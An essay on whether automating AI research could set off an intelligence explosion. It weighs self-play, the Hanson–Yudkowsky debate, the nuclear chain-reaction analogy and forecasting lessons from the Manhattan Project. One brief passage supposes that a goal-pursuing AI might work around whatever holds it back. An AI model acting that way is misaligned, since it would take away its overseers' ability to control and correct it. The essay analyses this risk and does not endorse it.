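Game-playing programs come closer to a loop with no people in it. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of the board game Go. It played millions of games against itself and learned to favour the moves that led to wins. Its opponent improved as it did, so it always had an opponent of equal strength to learn from. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

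AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players within days by learning from games against itself, without human examples. But it did not get better at designing Go programs. People had written its learning method, which stayed the same throughout training. Its progress also slowed sharply after rapid early gains. A system that did AI research would have to improve the learning method itself, then use the improved method to look for the next one.

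Go also gives a program a perfectly reliable score, because the rules determine who has won. Chan and colleagues describe a similar approach to mathematics and coding, where models generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. They think this approach suits much of AI research too, since an agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether it got faster, whereas experiments in biology are slower and noisier. That fits the experiments so far, in which agents did well when a program could score the results and badly when referees had to judge them. Self-play is therefore a good precedent for the parts of AI research that a program can score, but a poor one for deciding which questions are worth asking.

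### Researchers that can be copied

If AI research were fully automated, it would produce its own researchers. Chan and colleagues think this may set an intelligence explosion apart from earlier feedback loops. As AI takes over more tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one, until it speeds up nearly all of it.

The workforce could also grow faster than any human profession has. Chan and colleagues say that the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. They rely on price data in which the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. If all the savings went into running extra copies, a 100-fold increase would take about eight months at the fast end and just over two years at the slow end. Some of the fall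 came from cheaper hardware, so software gains alone would take longer. The tests also cover tasks like mathematics problems, and the cost of doing those may not track the cost of doing research.

For comparison, Chan and colleagues say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, citing the 2020 article by Bloom and colleagues. The 2017 version of that article gives only a 23-fold increase since the 1930s, though it measures spending divided by wages rather than counting people. If the lower figure is right, the contrast with an automated workforce is even greater.

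Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could have a large effect on progress, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That is plausible, but adding researchers need not speed progress up as much as losing them would slow it down. Losing nine in ten would leave important work undone, while those added in a tenfold increase might mostly try less promising ideas. In chip research, an 18-fold increase in researchers over 43 years kept progress at a steady pace. Nobody knows what a 100-fold increase within two years would do, because no field has ever had one.

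### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blog about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson thought growth could speed up enormously, as his own list of eras suggests, but he doubted that one small project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He also thought past growth was a better guide than theories about how an AI would work.

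Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, he wrote, but the bursts usually run out, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

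Hanson's best example of a group that might have taken off by improving its own tools was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

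Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, which did let one species take over from the others, because a self-improving AI would be changing the mind that does the inventing.

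The underlying disagreement was about method. An outside view starts from the statistics of similar past cases, and an inside view from the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already told Hanson that no past situation is similar enough to AI for an outside view to work. He added that analogies are no substitute, because people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer should be. In the discussion of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson replied that anyone can dismiss an outside view as a surface similarity and claim that a detailed analysis uses more information, yet most detailed analyses turn out no better.

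Hanson's reply is a good reason to distrust anyone with a detailed and confident story about AI. Yudkowsky partly accepted it. He held that when the causes of growth are changing, a forecaster has to reason from the mechanism but should not expect precise predictions. That is a reasonable position, though it means giving up the dates and speeds that most people want from a forecast.

Engelbart's team is a good precedent for AI as engineers use it now, to speed up part of their work. It is a weaker precedent for full automation, because millions of automated researchers might supply the thousands of small insights themselves. That would depend on how varied their ideas were. A million copies of one model may share blind spots that a community of different people would not.

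### What the lack of a precedent implies

Hanson's outside view also needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the odds. Lasting acceleration is extremely rare among sets of tools that have improved one another. Kremer's loop is the main example of one that increased the number of inventors, and it accelerated for most of human history. Modern research fields mostly show steady progress that requires increasing effort. All three classes are defensible, but they give very different odds. Choosing between them requires a judgment about the mechanism, because a forecaster has to decide which features of AI research matter most.

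No intelligence explosion has ever happened, but research has also never run without human researchers, so the past is only weak evidence about whether fully automated research would cause one. The absence of an event suggests it is unlikely only when the conditions for it have often been present. A valley that has not flooded in a thousand years will probably stay dry next year, but that record is little help in predicting the first year after someone builds a dam upstream.

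The lack of a precedent doesn't make an explosion likely either, since feedback loops in plenty of new technologies have had little effect. The historical cases are more useful for testing assumptions. Given what Bloom and colleagues found, a forecast needs special justification if it assumes the thousandth improvement is no harder to find than the first, and given what Kremer found, so does a claim that diminishing returns must always prevent acceleration. Physicists had no precedent for a nuclear chain reaction and settled whether one was possible by counting neutrons. The probability of an intelligence explosion also has to be estimated from measurements, especially of how fast automated researchers would improve or multiply compared with how fast their problems got harder.

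## How close is the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction?

A nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop simple enough to describe with a single number. It starts when a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom and splits it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and, on average, a little more than two neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons. The rest escape from the material or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting.

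The number is the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction begins with N fissions, then

fissions in generation n = N × kⁿ

A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 (subcritical), just sustains itself if k is exactly 1 (critical), and grows if k is above 1 (supercritical). Small differences in k compound over many generations. Starting from 1,000 fissions, a k of 0.99 leaves fewer than one after 1,000 generations, while a k of 1.01 gives about 21 million.

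Subcritical uranium can still multiply neutrons. A few nuclei always split on their own, and each starts a chain of fissions that eventually ends. If each fission causes k more on average, a chain averages 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions. That is 10 fissions at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so the neutron count climbs steeply as k approaches 1, before the reaction can sustain itself.

### Chicago Pile-1

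Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942 at the University of Chicago. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a roughly ball-shaped stack of graphite with lumps of uranium inside. The graphite slowed neutrons down, which made them more likely to split uranium. Each layer the team added to the pile raised k, because a smaller share of neutrons escaped before hitting uranium.

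The team predicted the critical point before reaching it, as Fermi (1952) explains in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that the US government released a decade later. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading to get a number that would reach zero at the critical point. This number fell from 390 at layer 15 to 70 at layer 45 and 9.5 at layer 54, along a curve that would reach zero at about layer 56.

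They stopped at layer 57. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1 until the team was ready. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The number of generations needed to double the reaction is then

n = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

A chain reaction goes through 1,155 generations in about two minutes if the generation time, from one fission to the next, is effectively 0.1 second, and in just over one second if it is 0.001 second.

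*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the doubling time of the reaction in Fermi's pile as two minutes. Fermi's own report gives about one minute. It also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which normally means the time to grow 2.7-fold and would make the doubling time 83 seconds. Fermi's figures imply an effective generation time of 0.05 to 0.07 seconds. The reaction was somewhat faster than in the popular account, but still slow enough for a person to control by hand.

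### Why a few late neutrons made control possible

More than 99% of the neutrons leave at the moment of fission. In a graphite pile, these prompt neutrons cause the next fissions about a thousandth of a second later. The other 0.65% or so are delayed neutrons, which emerge when fragments of the split nucleus decay, on average about 13 seconds afterwards. The average generation time is therefore

(0.9935 × 0.001 s) + (0.0065 × 13 s) ≈ 0.085 s

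So fewer than one neutron in a hundred makes the average generation about 85 times as long.

This slowing lasts only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Yudkowsky, who takes the delayed share as 0.6%, calculates that k for the prompt neutrons alone was 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. Without the delayed neutrons, Fermi's reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been about 0.65% higher, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the reaction by themselves, a point physicists call prompt critical. Yudkowsky says that a pile with a prompt k of 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second. With a generation time of a thousandth of a second, doubling would have taken about one second, still far too fast for anyone to respond.

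Below that point, control was easy. Fermi describes pulling out the last cadmium strip, waiting a few minutes for the reaction to reach the desired level, and pushing the strip back to about the critical position. Moving it a centimetre or two occasionally then kept the level steady. When one strip was a centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. The pile also had safety rods that weights would pull in automatically if the neutron count passed a set limit. The first run ended when the pile was producing about half a watt.

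### Applying k to intelligence

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 essay from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had already used the pile to show that a perfectly regular cycle can produce a sudden change. In the 2013 paper, he treats k as a return on investment. In a pile, both the investment and the return are neutrons, and an AI would invest thinking in becoming better at thinking. He then describes three possible outcomes, each with a different k.

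If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI trying to improve itself soon gains almost nothing. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one.

If k is just above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already reinvests what it produces and grows by a few percent a year, and AI would gradually raise that rate as it took over more of the work. No single AI system would matter much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it.

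An intelligence explosion needs a prompt k well above 1. Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in the intelligence of human ancestors. He also argues that an AI, unlike people, could use its discoveries to improve its own mind, by rewriting its software or taking over more computers. He calls such an AI "prompt critical" because it would not have to wait for new chip factories.

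He uses the pile to show how much can depend on whether one number is above or below 1, not as evidence for any of this. In a footnote, he points out that uranium atoms are not intelligent and adds, "No argument by analogy is intended". He has to argue separately about what the number is for AI.

His use of k has a problem, though. A pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays the same, whereas in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would shrink. If the neutrons stand for AI capability, a k slightly above 1 describes the exponential progress AI research already has. For k = 1 to separate steady progress from acceleration, the neutrons have to stand for improvements in the research process.

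### Two different jumps

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, warned in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) of another confusion, between the chain-reaction analogy and the jump in the power of explosives. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. That jump is unrelated to the analogy, which is about a single pile changing from almost inert to extremely reactive when someone adds a little more material.

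Chemical explosives use chain reactions too. Grace argues that nuclear weapons were so much stronger because splitting nuclei releases far more energy than rearranging molecules, and no energy source of intermediate strength was available. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

The need for a critical mass ruled out small, weak nuclear bombs, but Grace argues that progress would have been abrupt even without this threshold. People discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had strengthened gradually over those years, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump in nuclear weapons is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to improve abruptly when it crosses a similar threshold.

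More recent writers often compare AI with nuclear weapons without referring to k. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken AI chips to uranium because governments can track and control both. They also propose a form of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. Their case depends on how governments respond to a threatening project, and it could hold even if AI progress never accelerated.

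Researchers at AI labs usually describe the feedback loop without nuclear terms. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that he strongly expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't mention chain reactions. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe, in which better AI enlarges the workforce that builds the next AI, has the same form as a chain reaction, but a subcritical loop would have that form too.

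### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the comparison a mathematical form. It measures AI capability by the cost of using AI to complete a fixed set of research tasks at a fixed quality. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the cost adds the same amount to capability. Steady progress means that costs fall by the same percentage each year, and acceleration means that the percentage rises.

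He then asks what happens after one small improvement. It makes later research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. His reproduction number compares the two effects:

R = χa / σ

- a, the recursive gain, is how much each unit of added capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing held it back.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
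- σ (sigma), the frontier hardness, is how much productivity falls with each unit of added capability because the remaining ideas are harder.

Suppose an improvement cuts the cost of research tasks by 1%. If a is 2, it could make later research 2% more productive, and if χ is 0.6, the actual gain is 1.2%. If σ is 1, harder problems lower productivity by 1%. R is then 1.2, and research becomes slightly faster. If slow reviews reduced χ to 0.4, the gain would be only 0.8%, R would be 0.8, and research would slow slightly.

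Operational closure is different from autonomy. People can stay involved without lowering χ much if they check and use AI's results efficiently. Agents that work alone can still have a low χ if their results are poor, as with the agents whose NeurIPS papers reviewers rejected.

The pace of progress in Burtsev's model is a product of three factors:

pace = baseline research effort × ease of the next improvement × boost from earlier AI

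The boost arrives after a delay τ (tau), the time an improvement takes to reach the next system and make it better at research. Because baseline effort multiplies everything else, doubling it doubles the pace but leaves R the same. A company can therefore progress very fast by adding researchers and chips, even if its feedback loop stays subcritical. A stronger neutron source likewise raises the number of neutrons in a subcritical pile without changing k.

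That separation follows from the way Burtsev wrote the equation, and it may not hold in a real company. He acknowledges that more compute could also raise a or χ, or shorten the delay. If a company has good ideas but too few chips to test them, buying more chips would let more of AI's contribution through, and R would rise.

### Why a supercritical loop may look ordinary

When R passes 1, nothing jumps. Burtsev calculates how fast the effect of a small extra improvement grows near the threshold:

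growth rate ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the current pace of progress, so vσ is the rate at which harder problems alone would slow research down. The growth rate is zero at R = 1 and rises smoothly as R increases from there. If harder problems alone would cut the pace by about 60% a year (vσ = 1) and improvements take six months to feed back, the effect of an extra improvement takes about eleven years to double at R = 1.1, which is too slow to distinguish from normal variation in AI progress. At R = 2, it takes sixteen months.

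More research effort speeds up this growth only to a point. Once research is very fast, most of the time in each loop is the delay before the next system is ready, and the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most R per delay.

R also changes as AI improves. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that ideas become much harder to find near it. R then falls below 1 again, and the acceleration ends. A new approach could move the limit and start another round.

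He illustrates this with five scenarios that start in 2026 and differ only in the value of a. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI in 2050, a date he chose to fit surveys of experts. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

| Scenario | a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
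|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little, because Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour. In the weakly supercritical case, R only just exceeds 1 and falls back before AGI, yet the second interval shrinks from 72 years to 12. A slightly weaker loop that never reached 1 would give almost the same result. In this model, the strength of the feedback therefore matters far more than exactly when R crosses the threshold.

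### Several laboratories together

AI companies also learn from one another by reading the same papers, using the same software, hiring each other's staff and sometimes having access to the same models. Burtsev therefore replaces R with a table of numbers showing how much an improvement at each company affects every company, including itself. The table's largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number for the whole network, the factor by which improvements multiply per round once they have spread through it.

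Suppose each improvement at one of three identical laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the other two. Alone, each laboratory is subcritical, with an R of 0.6. Together they have an R of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so 100 improvements lead to 110, then 121. A small heap of uranium is similarly subcritical because too many neutrons escape, and surrounding it with more uranium gives those neutrons nuclei to hit.

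In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three open laboratories, each subcritical on its own, get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though one of them starts exactly at the threshold and the open group puts in 20% less research effort. Burtsev picked these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show that openness would be faster in practice. Competing laboratories often find the same improvement independently, in which case sharing it adds nothing. But the mechanism means a company could correctly measure its own loop as subcritical and still be part of a supercritical industry.

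### Thresholds and delays

The most useful part of the nuclear comparison is the distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons. AI research also has fast feedback, through software, and slow feedback, through chips. If software feedback alone has an R below 1 but chips bring the total above 1, progress would accelerate only as fast as factories could deliver chips, much as the reaction in Fermi's pile grew only as fast as its delayed neutrons arrived. Acceleration would not have to wait for new chips if software feedback alone had an R above 1, which is what Yudkowsky means by a prompt critical AI.

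In uranium, the two thresholds are close together. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that only about 0.65% separates a useful reactor from one that explodes. That margin is the share of neutrons that arrive late. No law of physics sets a similar margin for AI. The distance between the thresholds would depend on how much new chips contribute to progress, and it could be much wider than in uranium. The software loop might also never reach its threshold.

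No one can make delayed neutrons arrive sooner, but AI companies are always trying to shorten their research cycle, and automated researchers would presumably do the same. Ord describes one AI building a second and the second building a third, but the intervals between them need not stay equal.

A nuclear chain reaction also goes through generations much faster than AI development would. Fermi's pile could double with a k of only 1.0006 because it went through 1,155 generations in a minute or two. At six months each, the same number of AI generations would take 578 years. Only two cycles would fit in a year, so R would have to be at least 1.41 for the effect of an improvement to double in that time. An explosion therefore needs either a large R or a very short delay between generations, and an AI loop barely above its threshold would be harmless for decades at six months per cycle.

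### Fuel and ideas

Chicago Pile-1 was never close to running out of fuel. At half a watt, it split about 16 billion nuclei a second in more than 40 tonnes of uranium, so each fission left the next one practically as easy as before. A bomb's reaction usually stops because the material blows apart while most of it is still unused.

Research starts using up ideas immediately, which is why the formula for R includes σ. But unlike fission, which does not create more uranium, research can also lead to discoveries, such as the transformer, that open up many new improvements. We therefore cannot predict how long an acceleration would last by counting the known ideas.

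The supplement includes an imagined dialogue in which one speaker says that stacking uranium must be safe because every such process eventually reaches a limit. The other replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too. The reply is a good answer to the claim that limits guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that AI research has a critical point or that the limit on AI is high. For uranium, physicists could work out both the critical point and the limit from measurements.

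### What Fermi could measure

Neutrons are identical, and a pile contains so many that the average hardly varies. Fermi could measure k to four decimal places and expect it to stay the same for the next thousand generations, as long as he didn't move the cadmium. Each generation of AI, by contrast, differs from the last. A new model may be good at tasks its predecessor could not do, which changes a, and may need different checks, which changes χ. An R measured for one pair of models might therefore be wrong for the next.

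An AI that pursues a goal might also look for a way around whatever holds it back, and so might the company that runs it. Yudkowsky observes that if someone pushes a cadmium rod into a nuclear pile, the bricks won't try to push it out again.

No one has measured R for AI research. Burtsev says that existing studies do not separate a, χ and σ, and that researchers cannot infer R from benchmark scores alone, because extra chips and extra feedback can each make scores rise quickly. To estimate R, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research and how much harder that research has become.

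Cunningham and colleagues, whose condition for self-sustaining acceleration is closely related to Burtsev's, have roughly estimated whether recent AI meets their condition. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research more than 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made its researchers four times as productive, which would imply a gain of only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. This puts recent AI below the threshold, but they call the calibration "very rough", and the quantity they know least about is the effect of AI capability on research.

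Fermi's team used nightly foil readings to predict the critical point while the pile was still safely below it. AI companies have no equivalent measurement. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

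## What did early nuclear scientists know in advance, and what surprised them?

For nine years, leading physicists disagreed about whether anyone could make a chain reaction. At the end of that period, Fermi's team could predict their pile's critical point to within about one layer. Forecasts from those years and from the later weapons work rested on very different amounts of evidence, and some of the worst errors came late, when the physicists knew the most.

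### From "moonshine" to fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that people could not control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". The press reported that he had dismissed such hopes as "moonshine". In one version of his remarks, he made a much more defensible claim, limited to the methods and knowledge of the day.

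He had good reasons for doubt. Physicists then broke up nuclei mainly by firing protons and alpha particles at them. Both particles are positively charged, like nuclei, so nuclei repel them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, even fast protons hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. In *England 1933*, part of his later recollections, he describes waiting at a traffic light and realising how Rutherford might be wrong. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for a patent that included the idea of a critical mass, and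 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that it could break apart and release a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. He wanted to test all 92 elements but could not interest other physicists. After experiments with indium also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

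At about the same time in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element roughly half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The neutrons had split uranium nuclei. Fermi had also split uranium nuclei in 1934, but he mistook the fragments for new elements heavier than uranium, and he won the 1938 Nobel Prize for that work.

A careful observer in 1937 would probably have sided with Rutherford, because he was right about every method anyone had tried. Szilard's mechanism was sound, but he had no material in which it would work. One unexpected result in chemistry changed that within weeks.

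### Fermi's 10%

The discovery of fission narrowed the question to whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Szilard thought it must release some, because the fragments would contain more neutrons than stable nuclei of their size. Early in 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Fermi to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany.

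Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard told this story about two decades later, in *America 1938 through November 1940*, and it reflects well on him, so the exact words are uncertain.

The exchange now appears in arguments about AI, for example in If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. The exchange supports Rabi's point that a 10% chance of disaster deserves precautions. It does not prove that Fermi's estimate was bad, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But Szilard's argument about the fragments suggests that Fermi could have given a higher probability, at least for the release of some neutrons.

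Experiments soon settled the argument. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn took one afternoon to detect neutrons coming from splitting uranium, about two for every neutron absorbed. Fermi's group also detected them, using a different experiment.

Physicists still did not know whether a chain reaction would work in practice, because uranium and the materials around it also absorb neutrons without splitting. Fermi and Szilard next tried uranium in water and thought they had shown that it would sustain a reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. Szilard then turned to graphite, but by his account nobody in the United States experimented on chain reactions between June 1939 and April 1940. In the summer of 1940 physicists still did not know whether they would ever achieve a chain reaction,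 according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's official history.

### Thirty small piles

To find out whether a pile could sustain a chain reaction, Fermi's group needed to know the multiplication factor k for various arrangements of uranium and graphite. A small pile could not sustain a reaction, but they could place a neutron source beneath one and measure how quickly the neutron count fell with height. The more neutrons the uranium added, the more slowly the count fell. After allowing for leakage through the sides, they calculated k for an infinitely large pile of the same material, which would have no surface to leak from. If that value was below 1, no pile of that design could sustain a reaction, however large.

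The group built thirty of these subcritical piles before Chicago Pile-1, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives the results for the three main designs. An infinitely large pile would have a k of 1.07 with lumps of uranium metal, and 1.04 or 1.03 with uranium oxide, depending on the quality of the graphite.

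The physicists used these figures to estimate how big the real pile had to be, and they overestimated. It became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious calculation required. Fermi worked backward from the finished pile and concluded that the small piles had given values of k about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. The size a pile needs to be depends on how far k exceeds 1, which was only about 0.05, so the measurements had underestimated that excess by about 7%.

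The team had prepared for the opposite mistake by building the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth. If the pile fell short, they could seal the tent and pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they never had to do this.

The better forecast, layer 56, came from measurements on the growing pile itself, described in the previous section. According to the Department of Energy's history, Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick". On the day of the startup, he also told his colleagues where the recording pen would level off after they pulled the control rod partway out. He could make these predictions because the same theory of how neutrons multiply and leak applied to a small pile, a half-built one and a finished one.

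### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Another question, whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, could not be tested safely on a small scale. A bomb heats the surrounding air, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy made the next layer of air hot enough to fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the entire atmosphere.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Edward Teller raised the danger of a bomb igniting the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not produce the temperature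 or pressure needed for ignition. But when the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946, the year after the test. Burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The gain comes from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) each time they fuse. The loss comes from electrons, which take up heat from the nuclei and emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three compared the two rates:

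safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If this is above 1, the air cools and the burning dies out.

Because they had no measurements of the fusion rate, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, and in one version of the calculation they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, falling to about 1.6 at slightly more than 10 MeV (over 100 billion degrees).

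The factor of 1.6 applies to conditions no bomb could create. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees. The burning would also have to start in a ball of air at least about 57 metres in radius, because fusion products would escape a smaller one before giving up their energy to the air. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb split about a kilogram.

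Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They could not rule out that the burning might spread in some more complicated way. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates, but did not tell the young physicists who used it what the measurements were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed.

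Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report left out one reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the report's conclusion about ignition.

The popular claim that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher. LA-602 contains no such probability. It compares two rates, and its safety factor of 1.6 cannot be converted into odds without knowing how likely the underlying assumptions are to be wrong. The three-in-a-million figure is therefore poor evidence of what the physicists believed, and it should not serve as a precedent for how much risk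 a project may take.

### The Trinity bets

Before Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The scientists also bet on the strength of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, with Teller at the top and Oppenheimer at 300 tons. The bomb yielded about 20,000 tons. Rabi won with 18,000, reportedly the only number left when he arrived late.

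People in a betting pool pick numbers to win, so the spread probably exaggerates how much they disagreed. But they had real reason to be unsure, because a bomb's yield depends on how far the reaction gets in the millionths of a second before the material blows apart. The physicists could test the explosives and measure the plutonium separately, but they could not have learned the yield of the whole device from a smaller explosion.

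### A reactor that switched itself off

An earlier surprise came in a machine much more like Fermi's pile. While Fermi was still building the pile, the government was negotiating with the chemical company DuPont to build a $350 million plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium in large reactors. The first of these reactors started up in September 1944. It ran well for some hours, then gradually lost power and shut down. Several hours later it started running again, then lost power again.

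Fermi and the physicist John Wheeler traced the trouble to xenon-135, a gas that forms as the fragments of split uranium decay. It absorbs neutrons far more strongly than any material they had known about. Half of it decays in about nine hours, so the reactor could run again once enough had decayed. Wheeler had considered since 1942 that a fission product might interfere in this way, but he did not know which one or how strongly it would absorb neutrons.

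Chicago Pile-1 could not have revealed the effect of xenon, because the amount of xenon grows with the power and the pile made too little to notice. It ran at half a watt on its first day and at 200 watts ten days later, whereas the designers meant the Hanford reactor to run at 250 million watts. The Chicago measurement of k was correct for a pile with hardly any xenon in it.

However, DuPont's engineers had insisted on a margin and built the reactor with 2,004 fuel tubes, when the physicists had asked for about 1,500. Loading the extra tubes with uranium raised k enough to make up for the neutrons lost to the xenon.

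### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT, and thought it would fall between 4 and 8, but the actual yield was 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at 6 to 7. By all three accounts, the bomb was at least twice as powerful as its designers expected.

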